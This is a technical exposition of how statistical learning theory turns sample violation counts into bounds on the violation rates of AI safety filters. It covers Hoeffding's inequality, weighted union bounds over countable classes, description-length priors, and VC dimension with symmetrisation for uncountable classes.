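# Countable and Uncountable Hypothesis Classes in Statistical Safety Guarantees

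## What a statistical guarantee about a safety specification says

Statistical learning theory is the branch of mathematics that studies how well a model trained on a limited set of examples will do on new ones. In AI safety, it can turn a count of how often a model broke a rule on a sample into an upper limit on how often the model will break the rule in future. The limit holds with a stated level of confidence and only under stated assumptions. Its size depends partly on which other models the training process could have returned. The collection of possible models is countable if its members fit into a list and uncountable if it is too large for any list. The proof of the guarantee differs between the two cases.

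### From a rule to a loss

A safety specification is a rule that classifies each input-output pair as a violation or not. For a language model, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, write the rule as a set of forbidden responses. Every continuation of a forbidden response is also forbidden, so a model cannot undo a harmful answer by adding a harmless ending. Because nobody can write out such a set in full, they replace it with a "safety oracle", any procedure that takes a response and returns 1 for harmful or 0 for harmless. The oracle could be a list of banned words, a second neural network or a human moderator. As Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019) point out in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, the user only has to recognise undesirable behaviour, without knowing how often each possible model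 would produce it.

The oracle's 0 or 1 is the violation loss. For example, a filter that must block unsafe requests to a chatbot has a loss of 1 when an unsafe request gets through and 0 otherwise. A simple filter uses a classifier to give each request a score between 0 and 1, and blocks the request if the score is at or above a threshold. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe classifiers of this general kind that guard Anthropic's Claude models. They set the threshold of one classifier so that it refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic. Both figures are refusal rates, not violation rates. A filter can bring its violation rate to zero by refusing everything, so developers have to watch both rates.

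A hypothesis is one candidate filter, treated only as a function from requests to decisions. The hypothesis class is the set of all filters that training could return, and the developer must choose it before seeing the data. If the classifier is fixed and training adjusts only the threshold, the class contains one filter for each threshold. If training also adjusts the classifier's internal weights, the class is far larger.

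The risk of a filter h, written R(h), is its expected loss on a fresh request from a stated distribution. Under the violation loss, this is the true violation rate. Nobody can observe the risk directly, but a developer can compute the empirical risk R̂(h), which is the average loss on a sample. For example, a filter that lets through 50 of 10,000 unsafe requests has an empirical risk of 0.005. The link between the two risks depends on the sample being i.i.d., meaning that each request is drawn independently from the same fixed distribution that defines R(h).

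A violation rate depends on the distribution of requests. On ordinary traffic in which one request in a hundred is unsafe, a filter that blocks nothing has a violation rate of only 1%. The example here therefore uses a distribution made up entirely of unsafe requests, on which that filter has a violation rate of 100%. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) used *Lumos*, a programming language for writing such specifications, and found with 95% confidence that the model Qwen-3 (4B) has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information on prompts from an adversarial distribution. The same model could have a very different rate on everyday prompts.

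### Reading the guarantee word by word

The standard guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, the violation rate is at most ε. The violation rate is also a probability, but over individual cases rather than over samples.

The violation rate is a probability over future use. For the filter, the random element is the next request. A language model picks its words partly at random, so its violation rate may also be a probability over the model's own choices. Nazeri and colleagues fix a single prompt and ask how often the model would answer it harmfully over repeated runs, whereas Chaudhary and colleagues draw a new prompt each time. A 1% rate means different things in the two cases, so a certificate has to specify its source of randomness.

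The probability in "with probability at least 1 − δ" is over the random draw of the sample that the developer has already collected. If many developers each gathered their own 10,000 requests and followed the same procedure with δ = 0.05, at least 95% of them would, in the long run, end up with a true statement about their filter. Each filter has a fixed violation rate, so the statement about it is either true or false, and the 95% is not the probability that a particular filter is safe.

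Thomas and colleagues express this reading in their notation by requiring Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ, where D is the data, a is the training algorithm, a(D) is the resulting model, and g measures undesirable behaviour, with positive values unacceptable. Only D is random. If g is the risk minus ε, this is the statement above. They note that the condition therefore distinguishes acceptable training algorithms from unacceptable ones, but does not establish whether a single model is acceptable. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, apply the same condition to language models. Their g is the expected harmfulness of the responses minus a tolerance. A learned cost model scores the harmfulness, so the guarantee concerns harm as measured by that model. *C-SafeGen* (2026), a system of guardrails for text generation,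 similarly guarantees that the true risk stays below a computed bound with probability at least 1 − δ.

The last part, "at most ε", is an upper bound, so the true rate may be much lower. A developer can fix ε beforehand and check whether the filter passes, or compute ε from the sample and report it.

### Hoeffding's inequality for one fixed filter

Suppose that someone hands over a finished filter h, and only then does the developer draw n requests to test it. The number of violations behaves like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin whose bias is R(h). Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, limits how far the observed share can stray from the true one. Its one-sided form, for a margin t > 0, is

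P( R(h) > R̂(h) + t ) ≤ exp(−2nt²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for t gives the guarantee: with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample,

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 0.012, so the filter that let through 50 requests in 10,000 has a true violation rate of at most about 1.7%, with 95% confidence. Halving the margin takes four times as many requests, while cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.001 with n fixed widens the margin only from 0.012 to 0.019.

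Lecture slides from Georgia Tech give the derivation. Let G be the gap R(h) − R̂(h), and let λ be any positive number. The gap exceeds t exactly when exp(λnG) exceeds exp(λnt). Markov's inequality limits the probability that a non-negative quantity exceeds a given level to its mean divided by that level, so the probability that G exceeds t is at most the mean of exp(λnG) times exp(−λnt). Because the losses on the n requests are independent, the mean splits into a product of n factors, one per request. A lemma, also due to Hoeffding, shows that each factor is at most exp(λ²/8) when the loss lies between 0 and 1. The probability is therefore at most exp(nλ²/8 − λnt), which is smallest at λ = 4t, where it equals exp(−2nt²).

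This argument holds regardless of how the filter works or what the distribution looks like, but its bound is loose when violations are rare. A filter with violation rate p blocks all of 10,000 unsafe requests with probability (1 − p)^10,000, which drops below 0.05 once p passes roughly 0.0003. If the filter blocks every request in the test, the exact calculation therefore gives a bound of roughly 0.0003, about one-fortieth of Hoeffding's 0.012. Nazeri et al. and Chaudhary et al. both use an exact method of this sort, the Clopper-Pearson interval.

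The sample size must also be fixed in advance. If a developer keeps testing and stops when the count looks good, n depends on the data. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem with a version of Hoeffding's bound that holds for every sample size simultaneously, so it remains valid even if testing stops early.

### Why the inequality fails for a filter chosen on the same data

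In practice, the filter is rarely fixed before the data are seen. Training compares many candidates on the sample and keeps one that did well there. Hoeffding's inequality is no longer valid for a filter chosen this way, as Chan (2020) warns in course notes.

Abu-Mostafa (2012) uses coins to show why in *Is Learning Feasible?*, a lecture at Caltech. A fair coin tossed ten times has about a 0.1% chance of coming up heads every time. If 1,000 fair coins are each tossed ten times, the chance that at least one comes up heads every time is about 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%.

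Coin tosses can also produce filters. Suppose a developer makes 1,000 filters, each by tossing a coin for every possible request to choose "block" or "pass". Every filter has a true violation rate of about one half, and none uses any information about which requests are unsafe. If the developer tests them all on the same ten unsafe requests, the probability that at least one filter blocks all ten is 63%. Hoeffding's margin for n = 10 and δ = 0.05 is 0.39, so a developer who picked that filter and applied the inequality to it would report a violation rate of at most 39%, when the true rate is about 50%.

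A larger sample reduces the error but does not restore the confidence level. On 10,000 requests, a single coin-flip filter has only about a 0.7% chance of getting a 95% bound below 50%. Among 1,000 such filters, about seven will get one on average, and the chance that at least one does is above 99.9%. The bound reported for the best filter therefore holds with a probability of less than 0.1%, rather than the claimed 95%. That filter typically lets through around 48.4% of the requests, which gives a bound of about 49.6%. This is close to the true rate of 50% because a thousand filters is a small class by the standards of machine learning.

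The derivation fails for a filter chosen by comparing filters on the sample, because the step that splits the mean into a product requires the losses on different requests to be independent. They are independent for a fixed filter, but when the sample determines the choice, swapping a single request may change which filter is chosen, and with it the losses on all the other requests. The chosen filter and its true risk are also random, since both depend on the sample.

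The same problem appears in work on deployed safeguards. *The Entanglement Wall (2026)*, a study of detectors that use a language model's internal activations to identify harmful requests, warns that choosing a threshold based on the final test errors adapts the rule to that benchmark. Chittepu and colleagues call this the multiple comparisons problem, in which repeated evaluations on one dataset lead to overconfidence that a candidate will pass. They run their final safety test on held-out data, so the candidate counts as a fixed model for that test.

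If the developer wants a guarantee from the same data that chose the filter, the bound has to hold for the whole class at once. Call it a bad event for h when R(h) exceeds R̂(h) + t. Hoeffding's inequality makes each bad event unlikely on its own, but the developer needs it to be unlikely that a bad event happens for any filter in the class. The bound then covers whichever filter is chosen. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, expresses this as control of the largest gap between empirical and true error over the entire class. In the example of the thousand coin-flip filters, the bound holds with probability 95% for each filter separately, but not for all of them at once, and only a guarantee for all of them at once remains valid after the data are used to choose a filter. *C-SafeGen* has one theorem for a single configuration of its guardrails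 and another for a set of configurations, which controls the chance that any member of the set gets a wrong certificate.

### Countable and uncountable classes

How to limit the chance of any bad event depends on how many filters there are. If the threshold may take only the values 0.00, 0.01 and so on up to 1.00, the class has 101 members and is finite. An infinite class may still be countable, which means that someone could arrange its members as first, second, third and so on, with each one turning up after finitely many steps. (Finite sets count as countable too.)

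Thresholds that are fractions form a countable set, because every fraction between 0 and 1 appears in a list ordered by denominator: 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4, and so on. Computer programs are countable for a similar reason. A program is a finite string of characters from a finite alphabet, so programs can be listed by length, and alphabetically within each length, and each program has a finite position in the list. Every filter that anyone could write as software therefore belongs to a single countable class.

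If the threshold can be any real number between 0 and 1, no list can contain every possible threshold, even if the list is infinite. Georg Cantor proved this in 1891 with his diagonal argument. Given any list of these numbers in decimal form, we can construct a number that is missing from it. Its first digit after the decimal point is 4 if the first number on the list has a 5 there, and 5 otherwise. Its second digit depends in the same way on the second digit of the second number, and so on down the list. The new number differs from the n-th number in the n-th digit, so it is not on the list. (Some numbers have two decimal forms, such as 0.5 and 0.4999…, but a number written with only 4s and 5s has just one.) Adding the missing number to the list doesn't help, because the same method then produces another.

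If scores can take any value between 0 and 1, some request can score between any two different real thresholds. Different thresholds therefore give different filters, so the class of filters is also uncountable. The same is true, in theory, of classes of neural networks. Princeton University's *Basics of generalization theory* notes that a network with k real-valued parameters ranges over an uncountable set even when its architecture is fixed.

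For a countable class, the proof can use the union bound, under which the probability that at least one bad event happens is at most the sum of the events' probabilities. When each real threshold has its own bad event, the events cannot be listed and their probabilities summed in this way, so the proof must first find a way to treat many filters as one.

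## Countable classes and the weighted union bound

The union bound applies to any finite or infinite list of events, whether or not they are independent. To prove it, we assign each outcome to the first event in the list that contains it. This cuts the events down to pieces that do not overlap, so the probability that at least one event happens is the sum of the pieces' probabilities. Each piece is at most as probable as the event it came from. An axiom of probability theory lets us add the probabilities of infinitely many such pieces, but only if the pieces can be listed, which is why the proofs below need a countable class.

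From here on, Pr means probability, and P(h) is the prior weight the developer assigns to a hypothesis h before seeing the data.

### Equal shares for a finite class

Let the class contain M filters, and let δ be the probability of failure that the developer will accept for the class as a whole. The simplest plan gives each filter an equal share, δ/M. Hoeffding's inequality then gives each filter a margin of √(ln(M/δ)/(2n)), and the probability that a particular filter's true violation rate exceeds its observed rate by more than this margin is at most δ/M. By the union bound, the probability that this happens for any of the M filters is at most M × δ/M = δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore, every filter h in the class satisfies

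R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

This bound covers every filter at once, so it fixes the problem in the example of the thousand coin-flip filters. For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin rises from 0.012 to 0.022, and the typical bound for the best of those filters rises from 49.6% to about 50.6%, just above its true rate of 50%.

The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives ln M as the penalty for considering M hypotheses instead of one, and this grows very slowly. The class of 101 thresholds has a margin of 0.020, and a class of a million filters would have a margin of only 0.029. In practice, finite classes mostly arise in validation, when a developer trains M models and compares them on held-out data.

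The union bound is loose when the events overlap. Filters with thresholds of 0.50 and 0.51 make the same decision on nearly every request, so a sample that is misleading about one is probably misleading about the other, but the bound still adds both failure probabilities in full.

### Unequal shares for a countable class

Equal shares do not work for an infinite class, since δ/M shrinks to zero as M grows. The developer instead divides δ unequally, giving each hypothesis h a prior weight P(h) ≥ 0, with the weights summing to at most 1, and allowing the bound for h to fail with probability at most δP(h).

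First, apply Hoeffding's inequality to each hypothesis separately, with a margin t(h) that satisfies exp(−2n t(h)²) = δP(h). Solving for t(h) gives

t(h) = √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

Second, add up the failure probabilities. By the union bound,

Pr( R(h) > R̂(h) + t(h) for at least one h ) ≤ Σ δP(h) ≤ δ.

So, with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis in the class satisfies

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

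Setting P(h) = 1/M for each of M hypotheses recovers the finite-class bound. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) proves a slightly more general form for any loss confined to an interval, which includes graded scores of harmfulness. In this form, the margin is multiplied by the length of the interval.

The developer can give the i-th entry in the previous section's list of fractional thresholds a weight of 1/(i(i+1)). These weights sum to 1, because 1/(i(i+1)) equals 1/i − 1/(i+1) and neighbouring terms cancel. The threshold 1/2 is third on the list and has a weight of 1/12, so for n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05 its margin is 0.017. The threshold 0.37, which is 37/100, is in position 3,020. Its weight is about one in nine million and its margin is 0.031. In the class of 101 thresholds its margin is 0.020, so allowing every fraction as a threshold widens this filter's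 margin by about one percentage point.

The weights on an infinite list cannot all be equal. If every hypothesis had a weight of 0.001, the first 1,001 would exceed the permitted total, and any smaller positive weight would exceed it further down the list. A weight of zero does not work either, because it makes ln(1/P(h)) infinite. An exercise in *Understanding Machine Learning*, a 2014 textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David, gives a stronger result. The weights cannot even be non-decreasing, because every weight after the first positive one would be at least as large, and the total would again exceed the limit.

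The weights must therefore fall towards zero, but they can fall slowly. A weight of 1/i for the i-th hypothesis is slightly too large, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* points out that the weight 1/(i(i+1)) falls almost as slowly as possible. This weight adds about 2 ln i to the numerator in the bound, whereas a finite class of i equally weighted hypotheses adds ln i.

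Because the weights approach zero, the margins have no common upper bound. For any sample size, hypotheses far enough down the list have margins above 1. Under this bound, the number of examples needed for a given margin depends on the hypothesis. Learning theorists call this nonuniform learnability.

### Choosing the weights

The developer has to fix the weights without using the sample. Hoeffding's inequality applies only to a margin set in advance, and if a weight depends on the data, so does the margin. Suppose the developer tests all thousand coin-flip filters, then gives the best one a weight of 1 and the others 0. The margin for the best filter shrinks from 0.022 back to 0.012, and its bound again holds less than 0.1% of the time.

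Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, discusses a similar philosophical puzzle. After seeing the data, anyone can write down a hypothesis that fits them perfectly and imagine a weighting that favoured it from the start, which seems to make the penalty for complicated hypotheses meaningless. Sterkenburg replies that the puzzle comes from misunderstanding frequentist guarantees, which apply to a fixed procedure. The imagined weighting does not belong to any fixed procedure, because a different sample would have led us to favour a different hypothesis.

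*Understanding Machine Learning* describes choosing weights as a weak form of committing to a hypothesis. A developer gets the smallest margin by committing to a single filter before the test, and a larger margin for each filter by spreading the commitment over many. Other information, such as last year's requests, can guide the choice of weights as long as it is independent of the new sample.

A badly chosen prior makes the bound loose but not false. The proof requires only that the weights are non-negative, sum to at most 1 and do not depend on the sample, so good filters need not have large weights. Wilson stresses that the prior in the bound need not be the one used in training. If a filter should have had a weight of one in a thousand but was given one in a million, its margin for n = 10,000 is 0.029 instead of 0.022, and the guarantee still holds with 95% confidence. The weights here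 only determine how δ is divided among the hypotheses, whereas prior probabilities in Bayesian statistics represent degrees of belief, and an error in them can make the conclusion wrong.

### Hypotheses with no observed violations

A developer may be interested only in filters that blocked every unsafe request in the sample. For these, a direct argument gives a better bound. Define

ε(h) = ( ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ) ) / n

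and consider a hypothesis whose true violation rate R(h) is greater than ε(h). The chance that it gets through n independent requests without a violation is (1 − R(h))ⁿ. Since 1 − x is never more than exp(−x), this chance is at most exp(−nR(h)), which is less than exp(−nε(h)) = δP(h). Summing over all such hypotheses gives a total of at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore, every hypothesis with no observed violations satisfies

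R(h) ≤ ( ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ) ) / n.

Schapire and Feng (2018), in *Theoretical Machine Learning*, prove the version for a finite class, in which ln M replaces ln(1/P(h)). For the 101 thresholds, it gives a violation rate of at most 0.0008, about one twenty-fifth of the Hoeffding margin. The bound is smaller because it divides by n instead of taking a square root, so doubling the sample halves it. Zhao explains that this is possible because the Hoeffding bound requires estimating every hypothesis's violation rate, while this one only requires ruling out that a bad hypothesis passes the whole test by luck.

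Schapire and Feng also present a tempting but invalid argument that appears to remove the size of the class from the bound. According to this argument, if the filter that training returned has a violation rate above ε, it would pass all n requests with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. The bound would then be ln(1/δ)/n for a class of any size. Multiplying the probabilities is invalid because the filter was chosen on the sample, which is also why Hoeffding's inequality fails for such a filter. If training only ever returns filters with no violations on the sample, the returned filter passes the sample with probability 1, however high its violation rate is.

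### Weights from description lengths

For a class as large as all filters that could be written as software, the developer needs a systematic way to assign weights. One way is to write each hypothesis as a string of bits, its codeword, and give shorter codewords more weight. The description length |h| is the number of bits in the codeword of h. The code must be prefix-free, meaning that no codeword is the beginning of another. The codewords 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on form such a code, because the first 0 always marks the end.

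Kraft's inequality states that in any prefix-free code the sum of 2^(−|h|) over all hypotheses is at most 1. *Understanding Machine Learning* proves it with a fair coin. We toss the coin repeatedly, writing down 0 or 1 each time, and stop as soon as the sequence is a codeword. No codeword is a prefix of another, so we stop at a given codeword of length |h| whenever the first |h| tosses match it, which has probability 2^(−|h|). We stop at no more than one codeword, so these probabilities sum to at most 1.

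The numbers P(h) = 2^(−|h|) therefore qualify as prior weights. Since ln(1/P(h)) = |h| ln 2, the countable-class bound becomes

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( (|h| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) explains that, conversely, any weights P(h) summing to at most 1 define a code whose lengths are within one bit of log₂(1/P(h)). Choosing a prior is therefore nearly equivalent to choosing a code.

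Without the prefix condition, the sum of the weights would be infinite. There are 2^L bit strings of length L, each with weight 2^(−L), so each length would add 1 to the sum. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) fixes this by counting an ordinary code of length L as L + 2 log₂ L + 1 bits, which adds only about 21 bits for a file of 1,000 bits. If all the files have the same length and the developer knows that length in advance, no extra bits are needed.

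Nowak (2009), in *Errors Bounds in Countably Infinite Spaces*, builds a code of this type for histogram classifiers, and it applies directly to filters. Suppose the developer divides the range of scores into k equal bins and decides separately for each bin whether to block or pass, which gives 2^k possible filters for each k. A codeword can use k bits for the number of bins and another k bits for the decisions, so a filter with 50 bins has a description length of 100 bits. Its margin for n = 10,000 is 0.060. If the developer had fixed the number of bins at 50 in advance, 50 bits would have been enough and the margin would have been 0.043. The extra 50 bits allow the developer to choose the number of bins from the data.

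The following table gives the results for several description lengths, with n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05.

| Description length | Margin to add to the observed rate | Bound with no observed violations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 bits (one filter, fixed in advance) | 0.012 | 0.0003 |
| 100 bits | 0.060 | 0.007 |
| 1,000 bits | 0.19 | 0.070 |
| 10,000 bits | 0.59 | 0.69 |

In the last row, the bound for a clean record is the weaker one because the approximation 1 − x ≤ exp(−x) is poor when x is large. Without it, the bound would be 0.50. A filter of 10,000 bits is only 1,250 bytes, less than a page of text. At about 28,850 bits, or 3.6 kilobytes, the margin reaches 1 and the Hoeffding version of the bound is vacuous. A larger sample allows a roughly proportionally longer filter at the same margin. A margin of 0.01 for a filter of 1,000 bits takes about 3.5 million requests.

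Part of this looseness comes from Hoeffding's inequality, as it did for a single filter. The formula above gives a bound of 6.5% for a filter with a 100-bit codeword that lets through 50 of 10,000 requests. The lecture slides *The Simplest model of Generalization* replace Hoeffding's inequality with exact binomial probabilities. The bound for h is then the highest violation rate at which the probability of a count at or below the observed one is still at least δP(h). For the same filter, this gives about 1.8%. Each hypothesis still gets the same share of δ.

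### Minimum description length

Since the bound holds for every hypothesis at once, a developer can search for the one with the lowest bound, balancing observed violations against description length. For example, a 100-bit filter that lets through 200 of 10,000 requests has a bound of 0.02 + 0.060 = 0.080, while a 1,000-bit filter that lets through only 50 has a bound of 0.005 + 0.187 = 0.192. The developer would therefore choose the shorter filter, even though it let through more requests in the sample.

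This is a version of the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. Yang and colleagues describe the principle's general form, which treats learning as data compression. A sender transmits a model and then the data, encoded with the model's help, and the best model makes the whole message shortest. A complicated model is worthwhile only if it saves more bits on the data than it takes to describe.

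For software, description length can be file size. *Understanding Machine Learning* takes the class of all predictors that can be written in C++ and measures each by the length of its program after compression with gzip. (If the length of the shortest possible program is used instead, the weights become the Solomonoff prior.) Even with a limit of 1,000 bits, an exhaustive search for the best program would have to consider about 2^1000 programs. The bound applies to whatever program the developer ends up with, so it does not depend on such a search.

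Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David warn against reading the preference for short descriptions as a mathematical proof of Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are better. The same filter might take 3 bits to describe in one language and 100,000 bits in another. The first language gives a much tighter bound, but the filter's true violation rate is the same in both cases. Either language is legitimate if the developer chose it before seeing the sample. Sterkenburg likewise argues that the theory provides no way to identify the best weighting, because every weighting comes with its own guarantee. A short codeword is therefore evidence about a filter's safety only when combined with the filter's test results.

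### Where the proof stops for uncountable classes

If the threshold can be any real number between 0 and 1, the first step of the proof still works, because Hoeffding's inequality holds for each threshold separately, with any positive failure probability the developer chooses. The problem is assigning the weights.

Suppose that the weights sum to at most 1. Then for each positive whole number k, at most k hypotheses can have a weight of 1/k or more, since k + 1 such weights would sum to more than 1. Every positive weight is at least 1/k for some k, so we can list all the hypotheses with positive weight by starting with those of weight at least 1, then adding those of weight at least 1/2, then at least 1/3, and so on. Each step adds finitely many, so the hypotheses with positive weight form a countable set. The remaining thresholds, of which there are uncountably many, have zero weight and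 an infinite margin, so the inequality is true for them but vacuous.

Bad events that each have probability zero need no share of δ if there are countably many of them, because the probability of their union is at most a sum of zeros. This can fail for an uncountable family. For example, a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 equals any particular value with probability zero, but it always equals some value, so the union of these events has probability one.

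A class of filters can fail in this way. Suppose the scores of unsafe requests are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, and consider filters that block a request only if its score appears on a finite list, with one filter for every possible list. A fresh draw from a continuous distribution matches one of finitely many earlier values with probability zero, as Suzuki and Wang (2025) observe in *Overfitting has a limitation*. Every filter in this class therefore has a true violation rate of 100%. A filter chosen in advance will also, with probability one, let through every request in the sample, so its observed rate matches its true rate and its bad event has probability zero.

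For every possible sample, however, the class contains a filter whose list is exactly the 10,000 observed scores. That filter blocks every request in the sample, but almost surely every future unsafe request gets past it, so its observed violation rate is 0 and its true rate is 1. The probability that at least one of the bad events happens is therefore one, even though each bad event has probability zero.

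The set of possible values is countable on a real computer, as Suzuki and Wang emphasise, so the weighted union bound also applies to the memorising filter. Storing 10,000 scores at 32 bits each takes 320,000 bits, for which the clean-record formula gives a violation rate of at most 22. Since no rate can exceed 1, the bound correctly guarantees nothing about the filter, despite its perfect record.

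The union bound fails at the same step for real-valued thresholds, but a threshold filter cannot memorise a sample. Its decisions on the sample change only when the threshold moves past an observed score. Schapire and Feng count at most n + 1 patterns of decisions on n points for rules of this kind, so 10,000 requests divide the infinitely many thresholds into at most 10,001 groups, and all the filters in a group have the same observed violation rate.

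## Uncountable classes, the growth function and VC dimension

A filter's observed violation rate depends only on its decisions on the n requests in the sample. The filter either blocks or passes each request, so even an uncountable class can produce at most 2ⁿ different patterns of decisions on them.

Real thresholds produce at most 10,001 patterns on 10,000 requests, but substituting 10,001 for M in the finite-class bound is invalid for two reasons. First, the union bound applies only to events fixed before the data arrive, and the groups of filters that share a pattern depend on the sample. Second, filters in the same group can have different true violation rates. If no request in the sample scored between 0.50 and 0.51, filters with those two thresholds have the same observed rate, but a future request may score 0.505 and get past only one of them. *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative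 Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (Vapnik and Chervonenkis, 1971) solves both problems. It counts patterns on the worst possible set of points, so the count does not depend on the sample, and it replaces the true violation rate with the rate on a second sample, so only finitely many patterns matter.

### Counting labellings

A labelling of n points assigns a decision to each point. The growth function Π(n) is the largest number of different labellings that the class can give to a set of n points. It depends on the class and on n, but not on the distribution of requests.

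When n requests are sorted by score, a threshold filter blocks all those from some position upwards. There are n + 1 possible positions, counting the one above the highest score, so Π(n) = n + 1.

Now suppose a filter blocks a request when its score lies between two limits, a and b, and training chooses both. When n requests are sorted by score, the filter blocks a run of neighbouring requests. There are n(n + 1)/2 possible runs, plus the case where it blocks nothing, so Π(n) = n(n + 1)/2 + 1. For 10,000 requests, that is about 50 million labellings.

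A third kind of filter uses two scores, perhaps one for violence and one for fraud, and blocks a request if their weighted sum is high enough. If we plot requests with one score on each axis, the filter blocks the points on one side of a straight line. These filters are called half-planes, and they can label n points in at most n² − n + 2 ways.

### Shattering and VC dimension

A class shatters a set of n points if it can give them all 2ⁿ labellings. Its VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that it shatters. If it shatters sets of every size, the dimension is infinite. To prove that the dimension is d, we find one set of d points that the class shatters and show that it shatters no set of d + 1 points.

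The class of thresholds has VC dimension 1. A threshold of 0.4 blocks a request with a score of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.6 lets it through, so the class shatters a single point. No threshold can block the lower-scoring of two requests and let the higher-scoring one through, so the class cannot shatter two points.

Intervals have VC dimension 2. An interval can block either, both or neither of two scores, but it cannot block the outer two of three scores and pass the middle one.

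Half-planes have VC dimension 3. They shatter the corners of a triangle, because a straight line can separate any one corner from the other two or leave all three on the same side. The textbook chapter *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* uses Radon's theorem to show that no set of four points can be shattered. By that theorem, any four points in the plane can be split into two groups whose convex hulls (the smallest convex shapes containing them) overlap. Either the points form a quadrilateral, whose diagonals cross, or one point lies within the triangle formed by the other three. A line that separated the two groups would also separate their hulls, which is impossible because the hulls overlap, so no half-plane produces that labelling. The same argument in k dimensions, for filters that combine k scores, gives a VC dimension of k + 1.

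The classes in these examples are all uncountable and have small VC dimension. But the previous section's class of filters that block a finite list of scores has infinite VC dimension. For each subset of any n different scores, the class contains a filter that blocks the scores in that subset and allows the rest, so it shatters sets of every size.

A finite class of M hypotheses has a VC dimension of at most log₂ M, because shattering d points takes 2^d different hypotheses. The dimension is often much lower than this limit. For the 101 thresholds, log₂ M is 6.7, but the VC dimension is 1.

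### The Sauer–Shelah lemma

The growth functions of thresholds, intervals and half-planes are polynomials in n, while that of the memorising filters is 2ⁿ. According to the Sauer–Shelah lemma, there is nothing in between. A class of finite VC dimension d satisfies

Π(n) ≤ C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d),

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i points out of n. For n ≥ d, this sum is at most (en/d)^d, with e ≈ 2.718. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved a version of the lemma in their original paper, and Norbert Sauer and Saharon Shelah each found it independently in 1972. For d = 3 and 20,000 points, the sum is about 1.3 trillion. The number of conceivable labellings, 2^20,000, has more than 6,000 digits.

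The proof is by induction on the number of points, n. Each labelling that the class produces on the first n − 1 points extends to the last point in either one or two ways. If a of these labellings extend in one way and b extend in two, the class produces a + 2b = (a + b) + b labellings of all n points.

The first part, a + b, is the number of labellings of n − 1 points by a class of dimension at most d. The b labellings with two completions have dimension at most d − 1, because if they shattered d points, the class would shatter d + 1 points once the last point, which can be labelled either way, was added. So the count for n points and dimension d is at most the count for n − 1 points and dimension d plus the count for n − 1 points and dimension d − 1. The sums of C(n,i) obey the same rule, because C(n,i) = C(n−1,i) + C(n−1,i−1), and the lemma follows by induction.

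We can check the counting directly for thresholds. Let the last point be the request with the highest score. A filter that blocks any other request must also block this one, so only the labelling that passes all the others can be extended in two ways. Each new request therefore adds exactly one labelling.

### Symmetrisation

The remaining problem is that filters with the same decisions on the sample can have different true violation rates. A proof technique called symmetrisation solves this. It is used to bound the probability of the event B that R(h) and R̂(h) differ by more than ε for at least one filter h in the class.

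**Replace the true rate with a second sample.** Imagine that the developer draws n more requests from the same distribution. Nobody collects this "ghost sample", which exists only in the proof. Let R̂′(h) be the violation rate of h on it. Suppose that B happens, and pick one filter h whose observed rate is off by more than ε. The choice of h depends only on the real sample, so for the ghost sample h is a fixed filter, and Chebyshev's inequality applies. It shows that R̂′(h) is within ε/2 of R(h) with probability at least one half, provided that n ≥ 2/ε². When that happens, R̂(h) and R̂′(h) must differ by at least ε/2. Therefore

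Pr(B) ≤ 2 Pr( |R̂(h) − R̂′(h)| ≥ ε/2 for at least one h ).

The true violation rate has disappeared from the right-hand side. What remains depends only on the filters' decisions on 2n requests.

**We swap requests at random.** We pair the first request of the real sample with the first of the ghost sample, the second with the second, and so on. For each pair, we toss a fair coin and swap the two requests if it comes up heads. Swapping doesn't change any of the probabilities, because all 2n requests are independent draws from the same distribution. Schapire uses these coin tosses, while Vapnik and Chervonenkis averaged over all reorderings of the 2n requests.

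We now hold the 2n requests fixed and treat only the coins as random. For a single filter, a pair with two violations or none contributes nothing to the difference between the two rates, while a pair with exactly one violation adds or subtracts 1/n, depending on the coin. The rates can differ by ε/2 only if many more of the violations land on one side than on the other. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to these random signs, bounds the probability of this by 2exp(−nε²/8).

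**We apply the union bound to labellings.** With the 2n requests fixed, two filters that make the same decisions on all of them have the same difference between their two rates for every outcome of the coins, so the union bound needs to count them only once. The filters produce at most Π(2n) different labellings, so the probability that any filter's two rates differ by ε/2 or more is at most 2Π(2n)exp(−nε²/8). This bound holds for any 2n requests, so it also holds on average over the draw of the requests.

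Combining the steps gives Vapnik and Chervonenkis's bound:

Pr( |R(h) − R̂(h)| > ε for at least one h ) ≤ 4Π(2n) exp(−nε²/8).

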